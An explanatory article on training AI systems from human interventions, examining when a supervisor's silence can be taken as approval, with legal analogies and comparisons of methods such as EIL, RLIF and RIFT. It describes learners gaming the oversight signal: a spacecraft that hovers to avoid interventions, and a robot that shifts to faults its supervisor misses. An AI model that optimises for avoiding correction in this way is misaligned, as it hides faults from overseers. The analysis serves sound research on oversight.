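# Treating a Supervisor's Silence as Approval When Training AI

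## What is assumed when an uncorrected action counts as approved?

Many AI systems learn from a person who watches them work and steps in only when something goes wrong. Engineers train robot arms, driving systems and coding agents this way so that the person doesn't have to demonstrate every movement or grade every result. The method doesn't specify how to interpret the time when the person does nothing, but training procedures often treat it as approval.

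Suppose a woman watches a robot arm for an hour as it learns to load a dishwasher. She takes the controls twice, for a minute each time, once because the gripper is about to crush a wine glass and once because it has wedged a pan against the door. If the robot chooses a movement ten times a second, the hour contains 36,000 choices, and her takeovers cover 1,200 of them. She doesn't comment on the other 34,800. During those 58 minutes the arm placed some plates neatly, but it may also have scraped a plate or left bowls facing up so that they fill with dirty water. She may have been reading a message on her phone for part of that time.

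She is the supervisor, who watches the system and can stop or correct it (usually a person, sometimes another AI system). The robot is the learner. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts that rule so that actions marked as good become more likely and actions marked as bad become less likely. Its learned objective is what it ends up pursuing. Engineers may store the objective as an explicit score, called a reward function, or it may exist only implicitly in what the policy does. An intervention is any act by the supervisor that stops, overrides or corrects the learner, and silence is the absence of an intervention while the learner acts. Complaining aloud without intervening therefore still counts as silence. A fault is behaviour she would object to if she saw it, understood it and had time to act, even if she misses it in practice.

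In this scene she alone decides when to take over. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, calls this arrangement human-gated and contrasts it with robot-gated systems, where software decides when to hand over control. The difference affects whether silence can count as approval, because a person waiting for the software to hand over control has not judged what the robot did in the meantime.

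Korkmaz and Bıyık use a similar dishwasher example in *MILE*, a method for training robots from interventions. They write that if the person chose not to intervene, the robot's actions "were already good enough". More generally, the assumption is that if the learner took action *a* in situation *s* and the supervisor did not intervene, then *a* was acceptable in *s*. Equivalently, whenever the learner does something unacceptable, the supervisor intervenes. This is a claim about the supervisor, and it can be false for reasons unrelated to how well the robot loads dishes.

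### What has to be true of the supervisor

For silence to mean that an action was acceptable, the supervisor must

- have been watching at that moment;
- have been able to perceive the fault and recognise it as one;
- have had the time and the means to act;
- have thought the fault worth the cost of acting;
- have known that the learner would take silence as approval.

Treating an uncorrected action as approved assumes that the supervisor was paying attention and had enough time to intervene. A glass that slips off a kitchen counter reaches the floor in under half a second, so a person's failure to stop it doesn't show that they approved.

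A supervisor can see a fault without recognising it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices who supervised a robot exploring an area said afterwards that they had relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress. *Q-OIL* (2026) found a similar pattern in the logs of eight people supervising simulated robot tasks, who tended to step in when progress stalled. A robot that moves briskly while doing the wrong thing gives no such sign. The upturned bowls in the dishwasher are a fault of this kind, at least for a supervisor who has never thought about where the water goes.

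Cost is the condition that Korkmaz and Bıyık treat most carefully. They imagine a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. If the jar is glass, the person is likely to take over. If it is plastic, she may let the robot carry on, since not much can go wrong. For any given action that the supervisor would take herself, their model gives the chance of an intervention as

P(intervene) = Φ(G − c)

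where G is how much better her action would be than the one she expects from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take a fault for which G is 2. If intervening is free (c = 0), she steps in about 98 percent of the time. If c is 4, she steps in about 2 percent of the time, and the robot has behaved no better. In their simulations Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c to keep interventions below 30 percent of the robot's running time, so the amount of silence in the data was partly a setting that they chose.

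The formula also has no term for the supervisor looking away, so the supervisor in the model is always watching. And G depends on what she *expects* the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue, reasonably, that a moving robot can't show a person each action before taking it, so she has to decide based on a forecast. Her silence then indicates confidence in the action she expected, which may differ from the one the robot took.

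The last condition, knowing how silence will be read, is easy to overlook because a supervisor can correct a fault without it. But this knowledge changes what people bother to correct. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates several jobs that a human overseer may have: taking control to prevent harm, giving the learner corrective actions to imitate, auditing whether an outcome was good, and authorising a change. A supervisor who believes she is there to prevent breakages will leave the bowls alone, because nothing is breaking. If the training procedure then counts the bowls as approved, it treats her inaction as instruction for the learner, although she thought her job was to prevent damage.

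### Silence in law and diplomacy

Lawyers and diplomats have long had to decide when silence counts as consent, and they seldom let it count without conditions.

The nearest legal idea is acquiescence. In domestic law, a person acquiesces by knowingly standing by while someone else infringes their rights, and states can acquiesce too. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to decide whether a temple on the border between Thailand and Cambodia lay on the Cambodian side. A map drawn by French officers in 1907 had put it there. The government of Siam, as Thailand was then called, had asked for the maps and received fifty sets, and it raised no objection for many years. Thailand argued that merely failing to object could not bind it. The ICJ disagreed because the circumstances called for some reaction within a reasonable period. It quoted a Latin maxim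 that whoever keeps silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and was able to. People usually cite the maxim without that condition.

The International Law Commission (2018), in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law*, set out similar conditions for treating a state's failure to react as evidence that it accepts a practice as law. The state must have known of the practice and had enough time and ability to act, and the practice must have called for a reaction, usually because it harmed that state's own interests. These rules support the conditions about attention, time and means quite directly, but give weaker support to the condition about the burden of reacting. Whether a reaction was called for depends on how much was at stake, but not on how hard it would have been to react. Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, criticizes an influential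 1950 argument by the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht on this point, because it ignored that small and weak states were bound to stay silent in most such cases.

The legal test is also looser than a learner needs. A court may accept constructive knowledge, meaning that the matter was so public that the state must be assumed to have known about it. That may be fair to governments, but it is a poor way to find out whether a supervisor actually saw what the learner did.

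Azaria's account of why courts infer acceptance from silence helps to show how far the comparison goes. When a judge needs to know what a silence meant and can't find out, a presumption lets the judge proceed by linking a known fact (silence) to an unknown one (acceptance). One justification is that states are quick to protest when someone challenges their rights, so a state that knew and could have protested probably did accept. But Azaria points out that a state may meet every condition and still be silent for other reasons. It may want to keep its options open, or it may stand to lose trade or goodwill by speaking. Courts tolerate the resulting errors because predictable relations between states and the law's ability to develop are highly valued.

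The designer of a training procedure has a similar problem and must decide how to treat 34,800 unlabelled choices. The argument from probability applies here to the extent that the conditions hold, but the argument from stability mostly does not. Settling a border has some value even if a silence was misread, whereas a robot trained on a misread silence has only learned to do something its supervisor dislikes.

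Diplomats use silence more deliberately, through a "silence procedure" that adopts a text unless someone objects before a deadline. When the pandemic made meetings impracticable, the UN General Assembly's *Decision number 74/544* (2020) allowed its president to circulate draft decisions under this procedure, with at least 72 hours for objections. Under the steps that the UN General Assembly (2020) then published, every member state receives a letter stating the deadline. IISD's *UN bodies formalize silence procedure for decision making during pandemic* adds that the drafts were to be available in all the official languages. Members therefore get notice, a text they can understand and time to respond, and they know in advance that silence will count as approval. Members do use the right to object. In June 2020 the president of the UN General Assembly informed them by letter that an objection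 had broken the silence on a draft about how to hold votes during the pandemic.

The procedure does nothing to make objecting easier, though. A state in a small minority may keep quiet for fear of looking obstructive, and organisations that use the procedure partly rely on that fear. This is convenient for a diplomat who wants a text adopted, but it can mislead anyone trying to learn what the members think.

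In an older English case, *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), the court did not treat silence as acceptance. An uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more about it, he would consider the horse his for £30 15s. The nephew did not answer, but he told the auctioneer selling his farm stock to keep the horse out of the sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued. The court held that the uncle had never owned the horse, since he had no right to make his nephew write back to avoid a sale.

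None of the conditions above explains this case. The nephew had read the letter, understood it and had more than seven weeks to reply. He knew how his uncle would take his silence, and he even wanted to sell. Inferring agreement from his silence would have been correct, yet the court still refused to treat it as acceptance. The case supports adding to the last condition that telling people their silence will count is not enough if they never took on a duty to object. English courts do not rule out silence altogether. In a case reported in 1979, the Court of Appeal inferred acceptance from a customer's failure over seven months to reject an insurance policy. A paid robot operator has arguably taken on a duty to object, but someone who bought a dishwashing robot and found a notice about training in the terms of service is closer to the nephew's position.

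### Approval, tolerance and no information

Silence can bear three readings, and the robot's log looks the same under all of them.

A supervisor's silence may mean that she saw the action, understood it, could easily have stopped it and was content. Even then, it shows only that she found the action good enough. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes this point about robots that learn from an emergency stop, where the supervisor can only press the button or leave it alone. Avoiding the button narrows the range of policies the robot might adopt but doesn't identify the right one. For example, a robot that loads the dishwasher in five minutes and one that takes forty might both finish without being stopped.

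Silence may also be tolerance, where the supervisor saw something she disliked and let it pass. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a person who steps in only when the robot's accumulated error crosses a threshold. A higher threshold means a later takeover, and the error builds up during the silence just before it. One experienced participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* described doing something similar, giving the robot time to explore by itself and intervening when its navigation proved inefficient. Tolerance does put an upper limit on how bad the supervisor thought the behaviour was, but using that information requires some idea of where her threshold lies. Treating tolerance as approval assumes that the threshold is zero. The International Law Commission makes the same distinction for states, counting their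 tolerance of a practice as evidence of acceptance only when it represents concurrence.

The remaining possibility is that the silence carries no information, because the supervisor would have stayed silent whatever the robot did. She may have been looking at her phone, the gripper may have hidden the plate from her, or the action may have ended before she could reach the controls. This kind of silence should not change the learner's estimate of the action. She may shift between approval, tolerance and inattention several times in an hour.

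A click on an approval prompt differs from all of these. The prompt asks the supervisor to allow an action before the learner carries it out, and coding agents commonly show one before they run a command. If she does nothing, the action waits, whereas the robot arm keeps moving unless she intervenes. A click therefore shows that she was present and knew that something needed her permission, which silence can't show. But it doesn't show that she read the request. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times in a morning may click the next time by reflex, which is one reason a high approval rate in a coding tool is hard to interpret. And because the click comes before the action, even a careful one only gives permission to try something and doesn't show whether she liked the result.

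## How do learning algorithms use the times when nobody intervenes?

A training procedure can discard the 34,800 choices that the supervisor at the dishwasher left uncorrected. A well-known method from 2018 does this, and several later methods grew out of attempts to use the discarded data.

### Learning only from corrections

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to teach a policy by example. Engineers record a person doing the task and fit a policy that picks the same actions in the same situations. But the policy makes small errors, which lead it into situations the person never got into. It has no examples to follow there, so it makes bigger errors. An older algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the learner act and asking the person what she would have done in each situation it reaches. In driving, however, people steer by watching how the car responds, and they tend to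 give poor answers when their steering has no effect.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for "human-gated DAgger", lets the supervisor decide when to take control. The learner drives until the supervisor judges the situation unsafe. She then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The algorithm adds her actions from these interventions to the earlier demonstrations and retrains the policy, but the training data leaves out everything the learner did while driving.

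Kelly and colleagues tested the policies on weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each policy started from 10,000 of the driver's actions, and each of five further rounds added at most 2,000 more. On a real car facing simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little driving can't establish much statistically. They also say in a footnote that the method doesn't suit settings where the person can't quickly notice an unsafe situation and react. When a supervisor misses a fault under HG-DAgger, the learner misses a lesson but isn't taught that the fault was fine.

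Discarding the silence can also cause problems, as *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example. A learner starts at a junction. If it turns right, all is well. If it turns left, it reaches a spot where the supervisor always takes over and demonstrates another left turn to get out of trouble. A policy that turns left at both places matches every recorded correction, so its training error is zero. A policy that turns right at the junction also has zero error, because it never reaches the trouble spot. HG-DAgger has no basis for choosing between the two, so the supervisor may have to rescue the learner on every run. In the same way, the dishwasher robot could learn to free a pan from the door without learning to stop wedging it there.

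### Treating silence as "good enough"

Spencer and colleagues proposed a remedy, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), in their 2020 paper *Learning from Interventions*. Earlier researchers who trained systems with explicit praise and criticism had already drawn conclusions from a trainer's silence, but they first estimated how readily each trainer praised or criticised. EIL skips that estimate and gives silence a fixed meaning.

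The method assumes a simple model of the supervisor in which silence means approval. She considers some region G of situations and actions good enough. While the learner stays inside G, she leaves it alone, even if she would have acted differently herself. As soon as it leaves G, she takes over and brings it back.

Each run then produces a stretch of the learner's own driving, perhaps followed by a takeover, and EIL sorts the steps under three labels:

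- *good enough*, for what the learner did up to shortly before the takeover;
- *bad*, for the last steps before the takeover;
- *intervention*, for what the supervisor did while in control.

A parameter, α_L, sets the fraction of the learner's run that counts as bad. A similar parameter can mark the start of the supervisor's recovery as bad too, since she may take over in a place where the learner should never have been.

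The learner keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The score is a cost, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest one. EIL turns the labels into constraints on Q:

good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B

bad: Q(s, a) > B

intervention: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

B is the threshold at which an action counts as bad. Spencer and colleagues set it to 0, but any value would work because only the scores' positions relative to B matter.

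Training can rarely satisfy every constraint, so EIL measures how far the scores violate them. For a good-enough action the penalty is max(0, Q(s, a) − B), and for a bad one it is max(0, B − Q(s, a)). Together these make up the bounds loss. If the supervisor let an action pass and the learner scores it at 0.4, the penalty is 0.4, and training pushes the score down. If the learner scores it at −0.3, there is no penalty. The classification loss covers the takeovers. It adds up max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the alternatives to the supervisor's action, so it is zero when her action has the lowest cost. EIL minimises

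bounds loss + λ × classification loss

over all the data so far, with λ = 1 in the experiments, then runs the new policy and repeats.

HG-DAgger is effectively the same procedure without the bounds loss. Adding that loss resolves the junction example because it penalizes the policy that turns left for entering a bad situation, but not the policy that turns right.

In EIL, silence only sets an upper limit on an action's score, where lower is better. Uncorrected actions scored at −0.1 and −5 both satisfy this constraint, so it doesn't rank one above the other. The learner also doesn't have to imitate what it did during the silence.

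Spencer and colleagues also prove that, after enough rounds, the best policy found in training has a loss close to the lowest that any single policy could have achieved on the same data. This guarantees only that the learner will come close to agreeing with the labels, including the "good enough" label that a fault gets when the supervisor misses it.

α_L sets how much of the time before a takeover is not counted as approved. In their experiments, Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps as the bad stretch because the car planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and they thought this mattered more than the driver's reaction time. They report that a poor choice of α_L gradually brings performance back toward that of HG-DAgger. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, a later extension of EIL, deals with supervisors who react so late that the bad stretch has to be much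 longer and also includes harmless actions.

### What the small-car experiments found

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a car one tenth of normal size, which chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Each learner began with the same very bad settings and one full example. In simulation, on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, EIL reached the lowest error with the fewest samples. On the physical car, with a human supervisor and the right turn, the results were more mixed:

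| Method | Supervisor's samples before collisions stopped | Total samples | Jerkiness of final policy | Average distance from obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 (never stopped) | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger needed fewer samples than EIL to stop colliding and kept slightly further from obstacles, but it weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to its training data, which consist largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL also trained on the smooth stretches where the supervisor did not intervene, and its final policy was about 38 percent less jerky, as measured by how much the steering angle kept changing.

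These results support using silence under favourable conditions. The supervisor had trained to intervene very consistently and had instructions to base interventions on collisions and jerkiness, so EIL's assumption about what silence meant was probably roughly right in that experiment.

A further simulation varied how strict the supervisor was. If she stepped in at the slightest imperfection, she did most of the driving, and the learner rarely met the varied situations it could have learned from. If she was very lenient, it received almost no corrections or demonstrations and failed to learn. An intermediate level of strictness worked best. But even the lenient supervisor applied a fixed standard, so her silence meant that the learner had met it. She therefore differs from a supervisor who misses faults, who has a strict standard but applies it only some of the time.

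Spencer and colleagues came closer to that case with a car-racing game. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned to play the game. It often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, so it let some bad situations pass and objected to some good ones. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first and then leveled off. Since HG-DAgger ignores silence, false approvals can't fully explain this. An inconsistent supervisor also gives her demonstrations in the wrong places.

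### Imitating what went uncorrected

Another group of methods trains the learner to copy its own uncorrected actions. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* to keep each new policy close to the previous one. A policy trained only on corrections can change a lot between rounds, and then it makes new mistakes that nobody has corrected yet.

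Uncorrected actions usually far outnumber corrections, so Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) draws equal numbers of examples from the two groups at each training step. In the dishwasher log, with 34,800 uncorrected choices and 1,200 corrections, this would give each correction 29 times the weight of an uncorrected choice.

Rebalancing the data mattered on a simulated task in which a robot arm threads a rod through a ring. IWR succeeded 87.3 percent of the time and HG-DAgger 75.3 percent. A version of IWR that kept the uncorrected actions but didn't rebalance them succeeded 74.7 percent of the time, so on that task the extra data didn't improve final performance without rebalancing. In a test with three operators and a coffee machine, IWR succeeded 87.5 percent of the time and HG-DAgger 69.6 percent.

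IWR copies even the actions that led up to a takeover, which are the ones the supervisor most likely objected to. Sirius, the system introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), excludes them. It sorts the data into demonstrations, interventions, robot actions just before an intervention and ordinary robot actions. It raises interventions to half of the training weight, keeps demonstrations at their share of the data, gives the actions just before an intervention zero weight and gives ordinary robot actions the rest. The excluded stretch is 15 actions, or about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.

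The dishwasher log contains no demonstrations. Its two takeovers exclude two seconds each, or 40 choices in total. Each correction gets a weight of 15, and each of the other 34,760 choices gets about 0.52. If the robot left a bowl facing up ten minutes before the nearest takeover, that choice stays in the training data as an example to copy.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, treating the excluded stretch as ordinary robot data made the policy worse, which suggests that the timing of interventions carried useful information. In another experiment, they limited the memory to 500 runs, about 15 percent of what they had collected on one task, and compared rules for choosing which runs to discard. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions first was the only rule that did as well as keeping everything, and sometimes it did better, so these were the runs that training could most easily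 spare. Each task had only one operator, though, and they note that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

### Rewarding silence

Imitating a supervisor's corrections makes sense only if they are worth copying, and often they aren't. *Q-OIL* later found that people's corrections improved on the robot's action only 52 to 70 percent of the time. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid such situations than to learn to slam on the brakes.

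Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. Usually an engineer has to write the reward function. RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) takes it from the supervisor's timing:

reward = −1 for the step just before an intervention, and 0 for every other step

No step can earn more than 0, so the learner gets the best possible total, 0, by never provoking an intervention. In their mathematical analysis, Luo and colleagues add 1 to every reward, so each step without an intervention earns 1 and the learner is rewarded directly for silence.

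Reinforcement learning also lowers the value of actions that lead up to an intervention, without a fixed window like the one in EIL. The learner discounts future penalties by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.99 and the penalty for an intervention is −1, an intervention 50 steps away counts for about −0.61 now, and one 100 steps away for about −0.37. An action that drew no objection can therefore still get a low value if it usually leads to an intervention later.

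RLIF doesn't need a skilled supervisor, but it needs one who steps in when the learner is doing badly. In most of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the supervisor intervened with probability β when her own action was better than the learner's by more than a margin δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. They set β to about 0.95, which made silence about 19 times as likely after an acceptable action as after a bad one. Few human supervisors could match that ratio for a whole working day.

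They also ran a version in which the interventions came at random, so that silence carried no information. In one task, a simulated figure learned to walk, and a good reference policy would score 100. A supervisor who could score only about 20 herself trained the learner to 103 by intervening at the right moments, but only to 19 when the timing was random. HG-DAgger, which copied her poor corrections, reached 12. When the supervisor was an excellent walker, random timing did almost as well as good timing (107 against 109), probably because the learner could also learn from her actions. But when the task was turning a pen with a robotic hand, random timing halved the score even with the best supervisor.

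Real people supervised two further tasks. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds, or 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 percent of the time after seven rounds. These tests show that one attentive person's timing can be good enough. Other researchers later examined what happens when the person misses faults or reacts late, which these tests did not cover.

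*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* gives an example of how RLIF's reward can go wrong. In a simulation, a supervisor stops a spacecraft if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF taught the craft to stay away from the ground altogether, so it drew no interventions but never landed. Once the learner has ruled out behaviour that leads to interventions, RLIF gives zero reward for everything that remains, so landing earns no more than hovering.

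The remedy in that paper, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, often one that learned from demonstrations, and maximises the expected discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)

where φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy's choices in that situation depart from those of the prior policy, and ω sets how much that matters. A spacecraft whose prior policy at least tries to land will keep trying, while changing whatever got it stopped. The preference among uncorrected behaviours now comes from the prior policy, so RIFT depends on that policy knowing something about the task. *UniIntervene* (2026) gets its preference from a task reward, from which it subtracts a penalty for each human intervention. A robot that avoids interventions by doing nothing useful then gains little.

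Recent work on mobile robots treats silence more cautiously than plain imitation does. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, accept that uncorrected actions are compatible with what the person wants, but they consider them too unreliable to copy step by step. Their method, PVP4Real, trains the learner to predict a value of +1 for the supervisor's actions during a takeover and −1 for the actions she overruled. Uncorrected actions get no value of their own. The learner estimates their value from the situation they lead to:

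Q(s, a) ≈ γ × (the best Q available in the next situation)

Q is now a value to maximise, unlike the cost in EIL. A step without intervention gets a positive value if it leads to a state where the supervisor has shown a good action, and a negative value if it leads only to overruled actions. In a driving simulator, PVP4Real completed more routes than EIL with fewer interventions, although the supervisor in that test was another trained policy that intervened by a fixed rule. On real hardware, Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot within 15 minutes, on tasks such as following a person and stopping when someone jumped in front.

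### Silence as a choice

None of these methods accounts for how likely the supervisor was to stay silent. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offered a general way to do so. They treat anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she is more likely to choose options that bring more reward. The learner then infers her reward function from her choices.

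In the case closest to silence, the person can switch the robot off or do nothing. Doing nothing means that the robot carries on with what it was about to do. Switching it off means that it stays where it is for the rest of the time. The probability of silence is then

P(silence | r) = exp(β·r(go)) / [exp(β·r(go)) + exp(β·r(stop))]

where r is the reward function, r(go) is the reward if the robot carries on, r(stop) is the reward if it stays put, and β says how reliably the person picks the better option. (This β is unrelated to the one in RLIF.) With β = 1, she stays silent about 88 percent of the time if carrying on is better by 2, half the time if the two are equal, and about 12 percent of the time if carrying on is worse by 2. If β is very large, silence becomes a hard constraint that r(go) is at least r(stop).

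The learner starts with a belief about which reward functions are plausible and raises the probability of those under which silence was likely. Unlike EIL or RLIF, this lets the strength of silence as evidence depend on the situation. But if the supervisor has only an off switch, her silence is evidence only that she preferred letting the robot continue to stopping it. For example, a robot that leaves bowls facing up still gets the plates and glasses clean, so a sensible supervisor would let it continue. The formula handles this correctly as long as the learner models stopping as her only alternative. If it assumes she could have turned the bowls over effortlessly, it will infer that she likes them facing up.

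The formula assumes most of the conditions required for silence to be informative. The supervisor is always watching, knows what the robot is about to do and what that action is worth, and can stop it in time. She doesn't have to know that the learner will interpret her silence, since Jeon and colleagues mean the method to cover information that people reveal unintentionally. Rewards apply only to what the robot does, so the formula leaves out the effort of getting up and pressing the button, which Korkmaz and Bıyık include in their model.

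The framework can represent a supervisor's inattention, provided that the learner knows when it happened, by treating her as having only one option, which is to do nothing. Doing nothing then has probability 1 under every reward function, so the learner's beliefs don't change. This describes a distracted supervisor better than a low β does. At β = 0, the formula has her pressing the off switch at random half the time, while a person looking at her phone doesn't press it at all.

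Jeon and colleagues warn of this weakness themselves. The learner doesn't observe the options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess about them can lead it to the wrong reward function. They add that a robot with a mistaken model of the person may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Repeated silence makes the problem worse, because their method multiplies the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback as though each were independent given the reward. Suppose one reward function makes a moment of silence 1.3 times as likely as another does. After 30 such moments, the learner would favour it by a factor of about 2,600, even if a single phone call kept the person silent throughout.

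### What each method takes silence to mean

| Method | Source | What happens to uncorrected actions | Meaning given to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Kelly and colleagues | Training discards them | None |
| EIL | Spencer and colleagues | Training keeps their cost below a threshold, except just before a takeover | Good enough |
| IWR | Mandlekar and colleagues | The learner imitates them, at half the total weight | Worth repeating |
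| Sirius | Liu and colleagues | The learner imitates them, except for the last two seconds or so before a takeover | Worth repeating unless a takeover follows at once |
| RLIF | Luo and colleagues | They earn 0, and the step before an intervention earns −1 | The best available outcome |
| PVP4Real | Peng and colleagues | They take their value from the situations they lead to | Acceptable, with a value that depends on what follows |
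| RIFT | *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* | They escape a penalty, and a prior policy ranks them | No objection, and no preference either |
| Reward-rational choice | Jeon and colleagues | They shift the learner's beliefs about the reward function | Carrying on was probably better than stopping |

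## How much does silence reveal, and when does it mislead the learner?

Suppose a robot takes 2,000 actions and 100 of them, or 5 percent, are faults. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of faults and never interrupts good behaviour will correct 90 actions. The other 10 faults remain among the 1,910 uncorrected actions, so an uncorrected action has about a 0.5 percent chance of being a fault. If she catches only 15 percent of faults, 85 remain among 1,985 uncorrected actions. The chance is then about 4.3 percent, only slightly below the 5 percent fault rate across all actions.

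Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the general result:

P(fault | silence) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − u)]

Here f is the fault rate, d is the detection rate, and u is the false-alarm rate, the probability that she intervenes on an action that was not a fault. The effect of silence is easier to see in odds, meaning the probability that the action was a fault divided by the probability that it wasn't:

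odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − u)

Suppose the supervisor intervenes on bad behaviour with probability d and on good behaviour with probability u. If u is zero, her silence multiplies the odds of a fault by her miss rate, 1 − d. If d equals u, her silence gives the learner no information about whether the behaviour was good. If u is larger than d, perhaps because unfamiliar but correct movements alarm her, the learner should think a fault more likely after her silence than before it.

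False alarms affect what the learner can infer from an intervention more than what it can infer from silence. If a supervisor who catches 15 percent of faults also interrupts 2 percent of good actions by mistake, the chance that an uncorrected action was a fault rises only from 4.3 to 4.4 percent. But she then interrupts 38 good actions as well as 15 faults, so only 28 percent of her interventions are for actual faults.

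The same arithmetic helps explain why treating silence as approval often works. Even if the supervisor catches only 15 percent of faults, the label "approved" is right for more than 95 percent of uncorrected actions. Most of that accuracy is due to the robot already behaving well. But the wrong labels fall on the behaviour that training is supposed to remove, and 85 of the 100 faults are labelled "approved".

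### Uniform and selective misses

Misses are uniform when every fault has the same chance of going uncorrected. Let q(x) be the probability that action x is a fault, and let d be the detection rate, the probability that the supervisor catches a fault. With uniform misses and no false alarms, the supervisor intervenes on x at the rate d × q(x). A low detection rate reduces all the intervention rates but keeps them in the same order, so the learner can still tell which actions are more likely to be faults.

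This follows from a more general formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived for labels that contain errors. In the terms used here, it is

intervention rate for x = d(x) × q(x) + u(x) × [1 − q(x)]

where the detection and false-alarm rates may differ from one action to another. If both are constant, the intervention rate rises in a straight line with q(x) as long as d is larger than u. For RLIF, which penalises the step before an intervention, uniform misses shrink the average penalty for a fault from −1 to −d. Every policy's expected penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best.

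Even when a supervisor misses all kinds of fault at the same rate, the learner needs more data because of the misses. Suppose one action is a fault 20 percent of the time and another 10 percent. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of faults intervenes on these actions 18 and 9 percent of the time, while one who catches 15 percent intervenes only 3 and 1.5 percent of the time. Telling the actions apart with the same confidence takes about seven times as many observations in the second case.

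Missed faults also cause problems when the learner weighs interventions against something else, such as a reward for finishing quickly. If a shortcut saves time worth 0.3 but always causes a fault with a penalty of 1, the penalty outweighs the gain under an attentive supervisor. At 15 percent detection, the average penalty is only 0.15, so the learner takes the shortcut. Missing all faults at the same rate preserves the ranking of actions only if the learner's objective depends on interventions alone.

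Uniform misses can also mislead a learner that labels an action bad when the supervisor intervened in more than half of its examples. If an action is always a fault, the supervisor intervenes at rate d. With enough examples, the learner will almost certainly label that action correctly if d is 60 percent and incorrectly if d is 40 percent. Lowering the threshold to d/2, or 20 percent when d is 40 percent, would fix this, because with no false alarms an action is more likely than not to be a fault once its intervention rate exceeds d/2. But the designer has to know d to set that threshold.

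Menon and colleagues prove that a threshold of one half is safe when errors in both directions are equally likely and always have a probability below one half, even if that probability varies from case to case. The proof doesn't cover a supervisor who misses many faults but rarely objects to good behaviour, because her two kinds of error aren't equally likely.

Misses are selective when the detection rate depends on the kind of fault. This can be harmless. If the supervisor catches clear faults more reliably than doubtful ones, her interventions exaggerate the difference between them but still rank clear faults above doubtful ones. Menon and colleagues prove a similar result for errors that depend only on how clear-cut a case is and are most common in borderline cases. They consider this a reasonable model of human labelling. The ranking can change when the detection rate depends on something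 else, such as whether she can see the fault from where she sits.

Suppose the dishwasher robot spills something in 10 percent of its runs and scratches the undersides of plates in 30 percent. The supervisor notices spills 90 percent of the time but scratches only 10 percent of the time, so she intervenes over spills in 9 percent of runs and over scratches in 3 percent. A learner that relies on her interventions will treat spills as three times as common as scratches, when the reverse is true.

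This matters once the learner has to choose between them. Imagine that a tighter grip would halve the spills and double the scratches. Treating both faults as equally serious, and counting a run twice if it contains both, the results are:

| Per 100 runs | Present grip | Tighter grip |
|---|---|---|
| Spills | 10 | 5 |
| Hidden scratches | 30 | 60 |
| All faults | 40 | 65 |
| Interventions over spills | 9 | 4.5 |
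| Interventions over scratches | 3 | 6 |
| All interventions | 12 | 10.5 |
| Overall detection rate | 30% | 16% |

The learner adopts the tighter grip because it draws fewer interventions, and the number of faults rises by more than half. The overall detection rate falls from 30 to 16 percent, although the supervisor is just as attentive as before. An engineer who measured the supervisor's detection rate before training would therefore overestimate it afterwards.

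### Why the log can't separate rare faults from missed ones

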